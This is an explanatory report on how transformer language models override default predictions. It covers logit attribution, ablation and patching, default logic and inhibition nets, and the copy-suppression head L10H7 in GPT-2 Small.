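# Exceptions and overrides in transformers: suppression, competing features, and whether they amount to defeasible defaults

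## What suppression and competition mean inside a transformer

Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, score every possible next word by adding up contributions from many internal parts. These parts often have opposing effects. One may raise the score of an answer while another lowers it or raises the score of a competing answer. Whether such conflicts are well described as rules and exceptions depends on what the parts are and how researchers measure their effects. Both questions belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow.

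*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) opens with the example "All's fair in love and". Words that have already appeared in a text tend to appear again, so "love" is a sensible guess for the next word, but the right word is "war", so the model has to rank "war" above "love". A user might also ask a chat model which sport a certain person plays when that person does not exist. The answer to such a question is usually the name of a sport, but here the model should say "I don't know". It is not obvious which reply comes first in the computation. The model might form a guess and then suppress it, or it might default to "I don't know" unless the name is familiar.

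### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. "Love" and "war" compete within a single run of the model.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the open model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) study in *MicroLens*, the vector has 2,560 entries and passes through 34 layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream is just the sum of the original vector and every output so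 far, and does no processing itself. Since layers can only add, a layer can delete earlier information only by adding the opposite vector. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and heads do this, and they suggest that the deletion may be conditional, happening only on some inputs.

At the last position the model compares the final vector with one stored vector per vocabulary token, u(w). The comparison is a dot product, and its result is the token's logit, or score. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too:

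logit(w) = x₀ · u(w) + c₁ · u(w) + c₂ · u(w) + …

Here x₀ is the vector the position started with, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the outputs that the model's components have added since. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call each component's term its direct logit attribution. A positive term raises the token's score and a negative term lowers it. The model rescales the vector just before this step, so the terms add up exactly only if one treats the scale as fixed. The terms also leave out the effect a component has through later layers, which may be most of its effect.

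The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(logit(w)) / Σ exp(logit(v)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the softmax. Only differences between logits matter, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, it is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the other logits are.

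### Heads, neurons and features

An attention head moves information between positions. For the current position i, it gives each position j up to and including i a weight a(i,j). The weights cannot be negative, and they sum to 1. The head then adds this to the stream at i:

output(i) = Σ a(i,j) · x(j) · W_OV

The query-key (QK) matrix determines the attention weights by scoring how well the vector at i matches the vector at each j. The output-value (OV) matrix, W_OV in the formula, determines what a position contributes once it has some weight. For simple models, Elhage and colleagues use the OV matrix to compute a table, with a row and a column for each vocabulary token, that shows how attending to any one token changes the logit of every token. Each diagonal entry gives the effect of attending to a token on that same token's logit. A positive entry means that the head copies the token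 by raising its logit, and a negative entry means that the head lowers it. On "All's fair in love and", two heads could put the same weight on "love", with one raising its logit and the other lowering it. Attention weights are never negative, so the difference in sign must come from the OV matrix.

This division of labour also limits what one head can do. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a one-layer model that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", which raises both "mind" and "bay" in either case, so the head also raises the wrong phrase "keep … in bay". The head cannot make an exception for "bay" after "in", so to avoid the error the model needs another component that lowers "bay" there or raises "mind" enough to outscore it.

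The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers and work on one position at a time. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream, passes it through a non-linear function and adds a fixed output vector to the stream in proportion to the result. The non-linear function matters for exceptions because it can act as a threshold, which the sum of logit contributions lacks. ReLU, the simplest common choice, outputs exactly zero for any negative input. A neuron can therefore respond to a conjunction of two cues, if together they raise its input above zero and neither does so alone. An opposing cue can also turn the neuron off completely, after which strengthening that cue has no further effect.

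Single neurons are hard to interpret, because most of them respond to several apparently unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and spread each concept over many of them. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild a model's activation vector z from a large dictionary of vectors:

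z ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Training penalises the reconstruction error. The standard version also penalises the sum of the strengths h, which leaves most of them at zero on any given input. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts on which it is active. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so that it can replace the layer.

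In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder with 30 million features on Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to draw attribution graphs, which map how features raised or lowered one another on a single prompt. Each graph describes a stand-in model built with the transcoder, so any mechanism it suggests is a hypothesis about the real model. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as fixed, so a graph will not explain an override that works by changing where a head attends.

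Some studies use a direction instead of a dictionary. A direction is a single vector in activation space whose strength tracks a concept or behaviour. A simple way to get one is to average the activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other.

### Reading and changing the computation

The logit lens reads a prediction off an intermediate layer by applying the model's final readout directly to the residual stream there. If "love" leads in a middle layer and "war" leads at the end, something in between appears to have overturned the first prediction. Zahedi and colleagues warn that a word readable in the stream may play no part in the computation, and that a word that matters may not be readable. Later layers might not respond to the early "love" at all, so showing that the model cancels it requires an intervention.

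In ablation, a researcher removes a component's output and runs the rest of the model. Replacing the output with zeros can push the model into states that never occur on real text, so many studies instead use the component's average output over a set of prompts (mean ablation) or its output on one other prompt. If ablating an attention head raises the logit of "love", the head was lowering that logit, either directly or through later layers. A small effect is harder to interpret, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss of an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair, and this can make an important component look dispensable.

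Activation patching is more selective. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the second with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart. If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced activation matters for that answer.

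The metric used to score the result matters especially for components that work against an answer. If the changed prompt has already lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.03, no component can lower it by more than another 0.03, so a head that pushes hard against the answer will appear to have little effect. Zhang and Nanda therefore advise against using probability and prefer the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, which has no lower bound.

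In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of some direction to the residual stream while the model runs, or sets a feature to a chosen strength. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues turned the features for Texas down and those for California up, and the model answered "Sacramento". Steering shows what a feature can do at the imposed strength, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does on ordinary text, where that strength may never occur. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibit a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which is a much stronger intervention than setting it to zero.

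### Suppression or competition

Suppression occurs when a component lowers a token's logit or another feature's activation. Competition occurs when two components raise different outputs and the model produces one of them without anything lowering the other. Either process can cause an override, in which the model doesn't give a response it would otherwise have given.

Suppression and competition are hard to tell apart from outside the model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose for now that the vocabulary contains only "love", with a logit of 2, and "war", with a logit of 1. "Love" then has a probability of 0.73 and "war" 0.27. Competition could reverse these probabilities by raising the logit of "war" to 3, and suppression could reverse them by lowering the logit of "love" to 0. The results are identical because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the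 logit of "war" is 1 higher than that of "love" in both cases.

A third token, say "hate", with a logit of 1 that neither process touches, separates the cases:

| | Logits (love, war, hate) | p(love) | p(war) | p(hate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 1, 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| "War" raised by 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| "Love" lowered by 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

When "war" rises, the bystander loses probability too, but when "love" falls, the bystander gains as much as "war" does. The odds between "love" and "war" are the same in the last two rows, so a study that records only the relative probabilities of two options cannot show whether one rose or the other fell.

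The effect on other tokens does not fully settle whether a head is suppressing one token or promoting another. Lowering the logit of "love" by 2 gives exactly the same distribution as raising every other token's logit by 2, because the two sets of logits differ by a constant. Calling a contribution negative therefore requires choosing a baseline, and one workable choice is the average over the vocabulary. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models handle multiple-choice questions, treats a component as demoting an answer when it gives that answer a lower-than-average logit. By that standard, a head that lowers only "love" is suppressing it, and a head that raises only "war" is mainly promoting "war".

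The logit difference is useful in patching, but on its own it can't distinguish promotion from suppression either. A head that adds 2 to the logit of "war" and a head that subtracts 2 from the logit of "love" change the difference by the same amount. The measure is good for finding the components that take part in an override, but classifying them requires looking at the two logits separately. Even the separate final logits are totals. A final logit of 0 for "love" could mean that nothing ever promoted the word, or that one head added 3 and another subtracted 3, and only the contributions of individual components distinguish these cases. Suppression can also act earlier in the network. If one feature keeps a second feature from becoming active, the second never adds anything to the logit of "love", and the final sum contains no negative term.

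### Defaults with exceptions

The standard example of a default is the rule that birds fly. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw the conclusion, although Tweety is still a bird and the rule about birds still stands. Being a penguin is an exception, a case where the general cue is present but the default should not hold. A conclusion that further information can overturn is called defeasible, and logicians have built formal systems for reasoning with such conclusions. The "love" and "war" example can be described the same way, with the earlier occurrence of a word as the general cue, copying as the default and the proverb as the exception. But giving the right answer about penguins does not require a default. A field guide with one entry for penguins and a separate entry for each bird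 that flies gives the same answers, and its users never have to withdraw a conclusion.

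## What theory says: default logic, networks with inhibition, and rival readings

Logicians also call defeasible inference non-monotonic. In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. If the premises A entail φ, then A together with any further premises B still entails φ. An inference relation is non-monotonic if adding premises can remove a conclusion, as when adding that Tweety is a penguin removes the conclusion that Tweety flies.

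This definition compares two bodies of evidence. It doesn't require anyone to reach the first conclusion and then retract it, and a person who hears both facts at once can go straight to the right answer. A transformer has the whole prompt available before it predicts the next token, so its answers can also be non-monotonic even if no layer ever forms the default answer. Non-monotonic behaviour is very common, since any classifier will show it if a new cue can lower a score. The behavioural studies under "Stated exceptions: negation, generic rules and irregular forms" can therefore show that a model handles exceptions, but not how.

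### Reiter's default rule

Reiter (1980), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, gave defaults a formal notation. A default rule has the form

a : b₁, …, bₙ / g

Here a is the prerequisite, the b's are the justifications and g is the consequent. The rule allows one to conclude g if one believes a and each b is consistent with everything else one ends up believing, even without evidence for the b's. In the 1979 report version of the paper, Reiter describes these conclusions as beliefs that one may modify or reject in light of later observations.

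The rule about birds becomes

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

Under a default rule, we conclude that Tweety flies if Tweety is a bird and nothing rules this out. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, "Tweety flies" is no longer consistent with the facts, so the rule doesn't apply to Tweety.

The rules conflict if "penguins don't fly" is also only a default, written penguin(x) : ¬flies(x) / ¬flies(x). Both prerequisites hold for Tweety, but applying either rule makes the other's justification inconsistent. The two orders therefore lead to two acceptable sets of conclusions, and the rules don't determine which to prefer. People prefer the penguin rule because it covers a narrower class, since every penguin is a bird but not every bird is a penguin. Giving specific information priority over general information in this way requires an additional principle.

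Specificity in this sense is a relation between classes and does not depend on how strong or rare a cue is. The prompt "All's fair in love and" is an example. Texts containing this phrase are a subset of the texts in which some word has already appeared, so what the phrase implies about the next word should take priority over the general tendency of words to recur.

Cautious Monotonicity, one of the rules logicians use to judge non-monotonic systems, already gives the specific case some protection. Write α ⇒ β for "normally, if α then β". Under this rule, if α ⇒ β and α ⇒ γ, then (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ, so learning something one already expected should not upset any other conclusion. Penguins are birds, and penguins normally don't fly, so something that is both a penguin and a bird normally doesn't fly. Learning that a penguin has feathers, wings or a beak doesn't change that conclusion either, since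 one expects all of these of a penguin.

### Rebutting and undercutting

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, John L. Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, his term for information that defeats a defeasible inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock illustrates undercutting with an object that looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the object defeats that reason, but it is no evidence that the object isn't red, since red things also look red under red light.

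Rebutters and undercutters would have different effects in a network. Suppose a bird cue adds 2 to the score for "flies". A rebutter might subtract 5 from that score whether or not the bird cue was present. An undercutter would reduce the bird cue's contribution from 2 to 0, so it would have no effect if the cue were missing. Presenting the exception without the default's usual cue should therefore tell them apart.

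A transformer can rebut a default by adding a negative term to a logit. It can undercut one if an attention head stops attending to the position that would have supplied the default, or if an opposing cue keeps an MLP neuron below its threshold. Once a component has written the default into the residual stream, later layers can undo it only by adding an opposite vector, so a late undercutter would have to add a larger vector for a stronger default. A component that only corrects overconfidence would be expected to do the same, which makes late suppression hard to interpret.

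### Networks that obey rules for defaults

Several groups have proved that certain neural networks draw non-monotonic inferences. None of the networks is a transformer, and the groups define inference differently.

*Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 1991) studies networks whose units pass activity back and forth until the network settles into a stable state. Each unit's activity lies between 0 and 1. The input holds some units at or above given levels, and the resulting stable state counts as the conclusion. In one example with four units, switching on units 1 and 2 activates unit 3. If the input also includes unit 4, which inhibits unit 3 more strongly than unit 2 excites it, the conclusion no longer includes unit 3.

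Balkenius and Gärdenfors's definition covers networks that are sure to settle, among them Hopfield nets and Boltzmann machines, most of which have connections of equal weight in both directions. It directly implies that the input is always among the conclusions, and that if two conclusions follow separately they also follow together. They have no proof of Cautious Monotonicity or its partner Cut, which lets a reasoner drop a premise that the other premises already imply. Their evidence for these two rules is a set of simulations of "shunting" networks, in which excitation has less effect on a unit the more active the unit already is.

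They give a counterexample for networks that simply add up their inputs. Units 1 and 4 excite each other, so each implies the other. Unit 1 also excites unit 2, unit 4 excites unit 3, and units 2 and 3 strongly inhibit each other. If unit 1 is the input, activity reaches unit 2 before it reaches unit 3 through unit 4, so unit 2 keeps unit 3 inactive. If unit 4 is the input, unit 3 becomes active first and keeps unit 2 inactive. Two inputs that imply each other therefore lead to opposite conclusions, which violates the rules.

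Neither the simulations nor the counterexample carries over to transformers. In a single prediction, activity passes through each layer once and never settles. The residual stream adds up its inputs, as in the counterexample, but the failure there comes from a race around a loop, and a forward pass has no loop.

Leitgeb's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* (2003) proves much stronger results about much simpler networks. An inhibition net consists of nodes that are either on (active) or off. Excitatory connections run from node to node, and inhibitory connections run from a node to an excitatory connection. An inhibitory connection blocks the excitatory connection without acting directly on the target node, which makes it an undercutter in Pollock's terms. A node is on if the input switches it on, or if an active node excites it through a connection that no active node is blocking.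 Connections have no weights, and a blocked connection transmits nothing, however many other nodes are active.

One example network has four nodes, plus one that is always on. Node 1 excites nodes 2 and 3, and node 4 blocks the link from 1 to 2. "Bird" corresponds to node 1, "flies" to nodes 1 and 2, "has wings" to nodes 1 and 3, and "penguin" to nodes 1 and 4. With "bird" as input, nodes 1, 2 and 3 end up on, so the bird flies and has wings. With "penguin" as input, nodes 1, 3 and 4 end up on, so the penguin is still a bird and has wings, but does not fly.

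Leitgeb matches classes of these nets to systems of rules that the logicians Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor set out in 1990. Every net in each class satisfies the rules of its matching system, and for every consistent set of conditionals closed under those rules, some net in the class satisfies exactly those conditionals.

| Class of inhibition net | Rules its inferences obey |
|---|---|
| Settles into one stable state for every input that expresses a formula | System C, which includes Cut and Cautious Monotonicity |
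| Also has no cycles | C plus Loop: statements that imply one another in a circle are interchangeable |
| Also "antitone": among the meaningful nodes, a larger input never switches on any further node | System P, which adds Or: if α ⇒ γ and β ⇒ γ, then "α or β" ⇒ γ |
| Has no inhibitory connections | C plus full monotonicity |

The second row restates a theorem from a first paper from 2001. The last row shows that inhibition makes these nets non-monotonic, since without it adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

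The theorems do not cover transformers, because transformers have graded activations and attention weights that change with the input, and because a larger positive contribution to the residual stream can always outweigh a negative one. Weighted connections alone would not exclude them, since Leitgeb notes that an ordinary weighted network whose units output only on or off behaves like an inhibition net. The theorems also require the pattern for a combined concept such as "red and large" to be the union of the patterns for "red" and "large". The features that sparse autoencoders find need not combine this way.

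The theorems also complicate interpretability research, because in these nets the whole wiring diagram encodes a belief such as "birds normally fly". Leitgeb writes that it will generally be impossible to read any content into a single connection. A network could therefore satisfy all the rules for defaults without any one part that a researcher would label a suppressor. Finding a suppressor would also not by itself show that the whole network satisfies those rules.

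Logicians also disagree about which rules a default reasoner should follow. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) treats the conditional "if p then q" as a licence to infer q from p when nothing abnormal is the case. Each conditional has its own abnormality clause, so the Or rule fails. A transformer that broke the Or rule could still be reasoning with defaults of this kind.

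### Weights as defaults

*Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2020) deals with multilayer perceptrons, which are closer to the MLP layers of a transformer. It starts with weighted defaults, where a positive weight makes a property plausible for typical members of a category and a negative weight makes it implausible. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) gives an example in which the weights for birds are +20 for flying and +50 each for wings and feathers, and the weights for penguins are −70 for flying and +50 for being black. An individual's typicality in a category is the sum of the weights of the properties it has. A bird with wings and feathers scores 120 as a bird if it flies and 100 if it doesn't. Flying lowers its score as a penguin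 by 70.

To turn a perceptron into a set of such defaults, they treat each unit as a category. If unit j feeds unit k with weight w, the default is "typical k's are j's", with weight w. They prove that the network's behaviour on any finite set of inputs is a model of these defaults, provided that each unit's activation function is increasing and has values above 0 and up to 1. This holds because the unit's weighted input is the typicality sum and an increasing function preserves order, so a unit is more active on one input than on another exactly when the first input is the more typical case.

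Each of these defaults has a unit as its premise and one of that unit's inputs as its conclusion. A unit for "flies" with an input of +2 from "bird" and −5 from "penguin" yields the defaults "typical flyers are birds" and "typical flyers are penguins", the second with very low plausibility. It doesn't directly yield "birds typically fly", the kind of default that matters for an override.

Which rules hold depends on the version of the semantics. Giordano (2021), in *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and back*, reports that when statements are either true or false, the semantics satisfies the rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor and can give priority to specific information. With graded truth, which the perceptron theorem needs, most of the rules hold, depending on how one restates them and defines "and", "or" and "if" for intermediate degrees of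 truth.

The conditions on the activation function exclude ReLU, whose output can be zero and has no upper limit. Attention is a bigger obstacle, because attention weights are computed from the prompt, so there is no fixed number to attach to a default. Giordano and colleagues leave open whether the mapping extends to more complex architectures or whether those need a different logic. Even for perceptrons, the theorem applies to every network with suitable activation functions, whatever it has learned. So the theorem lets us describe networks in terms of defaults, but it cannot be evidence that a particular network treats some cases as exceptions.

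Using weights to express priority is an older idea. *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks* (Pinkas, 1991) attaches penalties to assumptions and shows that every symmetric network corresponds to a set of penalised assumptions, and vice versa. *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks* (Blutner, 2004) interprets certain network activities as non-monotonic inferences and treats symbols as a high-level description of what the network does.

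### Soft laws

In the 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson drew a more general conclusion from neural networks, arguing that psychology has laws but that they are soft. A soft law holds other things being equal, and nobody can list everything that has to be equal. Some exceptions come from breakdowns such as a stroke or a lack of sleep, which occur in any science outside basic physics. Horgan and Tienson were concerned with exceptions that arise from the person's other beliefs and desires while everything is working properly. A thirsty person who believes there is beer in the fridge will normally go and get it, unless the beer belongs to someone else, guests are about to arrive, or any of countless other considerations applies.

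They took this to show that exceptionless rules over representations cannot capture human thought, and they thought networks were a better model because many considerations can bear on an outcome at once. Their view falls between a logic of defaults and a plain sum. They agreed with the logician that general tendencies and their exceptions are both real, but denied that each exception comes from a separate rule. A researcher looking for one dedicated suppressor per exception might therefore find none, even in a system that soft laws describe well.

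### Four readings of an override

If researchers find a component that suppresses the answer a general cue would otherwise produce, they can interpret it in at least four ways.

On the default reading, the model has a general tendency that specific evidence can defeat. The best argument for this reading is its simplicity. A model that has learned that repeated words are likely to recur can apply this to words it has rarely seen, and it needs extra machinery only where the tendency fails. It can also handle an exception that first appears in the prompt, such as an invented species of bird that the user says cannot fly. The tendency to treat birds as able to fly comes from training, and the prompt supplies only the defeater.

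The architecture supports the weighted-sum reading, because a logit is a sum of contributions. When cues are independent of one another given the answer, adding their log-odds is also the correct way to combine them under probability theory. A model that does this needs no notion of an exception. It treats "penguin" as evidence against flying and "bird" as evidence for it, and the larger total determines the answer. Studies of additive factual recall, covered in the section "Prompts that set stored facts against the context", give this reading some support.

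The calibration reading starts from the training objective, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose that copying gives a repeated word a probability of 0.9 in contexts where that word is right only 60% of the time. Counting only whether the next word is the repeated one, the average loss is about 0.98. A component that lowers the word's logit by 1.8 in all of these contexts reduces the probability to 0.6 and the loss to 0.67. The component does this without distinguishing the contexts where the word is right from those where it is wrong, so training would favour it even if nothing in the model represented exceptions.

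The combined-condition reading denies that there is a default to override. All the evidence is in the prompt from the start, so a model has no obvious need to compute a wrong answer and then remove it. It may have a feature that responds to "penguin", or to the whole phrase "All's fair in love and", and directly promotes the right answer, while the features that produce the usual answer respond only to ordinary cases. A large model has room for many such features, and well-known exceptions appear often enough in training text for it to learn them. Exceptions introduced in the prompt are harder for this reading to explain, because the model cannot already have features for them.

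The readings can be true of different parts of one model, or of the same part on different prompts. For example, an attention head that mostly corrects overconfidence may still happen to lower the right word's score when the model is completing a proverb.

### The penguin as a sum

A small example with invented numbers shows where the default reading and the weighted-sum reading come apart. Let a positive total mean "flies".

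| Evidence | Sum | Answer from the sum | Answer that puts specific evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (+2) | +2 | Flies | Flies |
| Bird, penguin (−5) | −3 | Doesn't fly | Doesn't fly |
| Bird, penguin, three ordinary bird cues (+1.5 each) | +1.5 | Flies | Doesn't fly |

The three cues might be feathers, wings and a beak. The first two rows can't distinguish between the readings, and many experiments on overrides test only cases like those. In the third row, the sum gives the wrong answer because it counts the same evidence several times. Feathers are evidence that an animal is a bird, and being a bird is a reason to expect it to fly, but once we know it is a penguin, its feathers add no evidence about whether it flies. The cues are not independent, so the argument from probability theory for adding them doesn't apply.

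For a reasoner who expects penguins to have feathers, wings and a beak, the third row also violates Cautious Monotonicity. Under this rule, if penguins normally have these features and normally don't fly, then penguins with these features normally don't fly. The rule covers only expected features, so a sensible reasoner may well change their mind after learning that the penguin was seen gliding over rooftops.

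A sum can imitate strict priority if the exception's weight is big enough. The general evidence in the table comes to at most 6.5, so a penguin weight of −7 would give the right answer in every row. If weights double at each step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), each one exceeds all the smaller ones combined, and a sum behaves like a ranking. Saturation has a similar effect. If all the bird cues feed one unit whose output cannot exceed 3, they cannot outweigh an exception weighted −5, however many there are. The question about a model is therefore whether ordinary evidence can ever outweigh an exception within the range of inputs the model receives.

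### Five tests

The following tests are original to this report. "Suppressor" here means whichever component carries the exception's influence, even if it works by promoting a rival answer.

1. The default is active when there is no evidence of an exception.
2. The suppressor responds to the exception and not merely to the strength of the default.
3. Whatever causes the default is still present when the default is overridden.
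4. Removing the suppressor reinstates the default.
5. Piling up ordinary support for the default does not overturn the exception.

| Test | Default | Weighted sum | Calibration | Combined condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Default active | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for cases with their own entry |
| 2. Responds to exception | Yes | Yes | No | No suppressor to test |
| 3. Cause persists | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
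| 4. Removal reinstates default | Yes | Yes | Raises it in ordinary cases too | No |
| 5. Exception survives more support | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The first test is informative only on unfamiliar cases. A model that had only memorized facts about individual birds would also link "robin" to "flies", so a researcher needs a bird the model hasn't learned about. If the model still favors "flies", it has some general tendency, but this doesn't show that the tendency plays any part when the bird is a penguin.

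The second test is to hold the default's strength constant while varying the exception, and then to do the reverse. A suppressor whose effect grows with the default can still pass, because an undercutter acting late in the residual stream would have to grow too. It fails if it suppresses correct predictions as strongly as equally confident incorrect ones. Of the tests, this one bears most directly on the calibration reading.

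The third and fourth tests are best used together. In the inhibition net for penguins, the "bird" node stays on, but the second node that "flies" requires stays off because the link to it is blocked. A researcher who looked only at that second node would find it inactive, as the combined-condition reading also predicts. Removing the blocker distinguishes the two readings, because the link then works again and the penguin "flies", whereas removing the penguin page from a field guide leaves no answer about penguins. Both readings fit, however, if a single neuron detects "bird and not penguin" through a negative input from "penguin". Cutting that input restores the default, and the neuron can be described equally well as a combined condition or as an undercutter. A failure on the fourth test is also weak evidence by itself, because self-repair may supply a substitute for the missing suppressor.

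Only the fifth test separates the default reading from the weighted-sum reading, and only one of its two outcomes is decisive. If adding enough cues such as feathers and wings changes the model's answer to "the penguin flies", the exception had no strict priority. If the answer stays the same, the exception may have priority, or its weight may just be larger than that of anything the researcher added. The added cues must also be ones that the exceptional case would normally have, because otherwise a change of answer might be reasonable.

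Weighted conditionals make this distinction even less clear. A system that passes the first four tests but fails the fifth still has general tendencies, evidence that defeats them, and conclusions that return when that evidence is removed. Giordano and Theseider Dupré would describe such a perceptron as a set of weighted defaults, and Horgan and Tienson might well say that it follows soft laws. Failing the fifth test rules out defaults that give priority to specific evidence, as people do with penguins, but it doesn't rule out defaults that come in degrees.

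## Attention heads that suppress copied words: evidence from weights and ablation

GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7, counting from zero) may be the most thoroughly studied suppressor in any language model. When the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, L10H7 lowers that word's logit. Without this head, the model completes "All's fair in love and" with "love" instead of "war". On this prompt, the head cancels copying where copying is wrong, as the default reading predicts. But L10H7 also lowers the logits of correct words, which is how researchers first noticed it.

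### Heads that write against the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. They call this task indirect object identification. Over 100,000 sentences, the model ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference between the two names was 3.56.

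To find the heads that act directly on the answer, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a variant of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the change reach the logits only by routes that bypass other attention heads. Patching any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 made the logit difference fall sharply. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, so they were named name movers. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 made the logit difference rise, which means that both heads had been lowering the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers.

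Name movers and negative name movers have nearly opposite effects on the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending fully to one name and checked whether that name was among the five tokens whose logits the head raised most. The name movers passed for more than 95% of names, against less than 20% for an average head. To test for suppression, the researchers reversed the sign of each head's output, and the negative name movers then passed for 98% of names, against 12% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses only a head's weights to infer its function, and it also classifies all three name movers as copying names and both negative ones as suppressing them. By the same method, each of the five heads also implements many other relations, so the label "name mover" may leave out much of what a head does on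 other tasks.

It is odd that training would produce heads that push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge, which lowers its loss when it is wrong. Earlier work on induction heads had found something similar. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text has just reached "A" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also described heads that search for the repeated "A" in the same way but make "B" less likely. Researchers now call these anti-induction heads.

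### How L10H7 suppresses a word

McDougall and colleagues proposed that negative name movers and anti-induction heads are both cases of a more general mechanism, copy suppression. It has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. The suppressing head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier occurrence of the token.
3. The head lowers that token's logit.

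In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word. Head L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" and makes "love" less likely. In a text about easy passwords picked by Adobe users, the model tended to predict "Adobe" again after "easy-to-guess Adobe". L10H7 made "Adobe" less likely, which helped the correct word, "passwords".

The same steps explain the puzzle from 2022. In the sentence about the store, name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. Anti-induction works the same way. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, induction heads predict the next token of the repetition and L10H7 lowers that token's logit. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several models on name suppression and anti-induction, and heads that scored high on one tended to score high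 on the other. L10H7 had the highest score in GPT-2 Small on both. So a component that looks specialised for a narrow task can be following a much more general pattern.

To see whether the mechanism matters on ordinary text, they tested it on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where L10H7 helped most, which account for half of the head's total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the text was already among the model's top ten predictions, was one of the two words L10H7 attended to most, and was among the ten tokens the head lowered most. All three conditions held in 80% of the sample. However, the selection favours the head because it includes only predictions that the head improved.

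### Reading the mechanism off the weights

A head's weights are the same on every prompt, so they can show what it would do with words missing from a sample of text. McDougall and colleagues used the output-value (OV) matrix of L10H7, a head in GPT-2 Small, to compute how attending to each token in the vocabulary would affect the logits of all tokens. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. On real text, the figure was 78.24% for cases where the head put at least 10% of its attention on one token.

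The words that the head suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "their", though the thousands of exceptions also include words such as "plainly" and "obtaining". An earlier "the" in a text does little to predict whether "the" will come next, so copying it in earlier layers is less useful and there is less to suppress. The head also suppresses words closely related to the one it attends to. In 42% of the cases examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one, such as "prison" for "prisons" or "wrapping" for "Wrap".

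Copy suppression also requires the head's query-key (QK) matrix to match a token predicted at the current position with an earlier occurrence of that token. To test this, McDougall and colleagues used the vector that scores a token as a prediction, u(w) in the formula for logits, as the query input, and a representation of each token as it would appear in the text as the key input. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match for a prediction was the same token.

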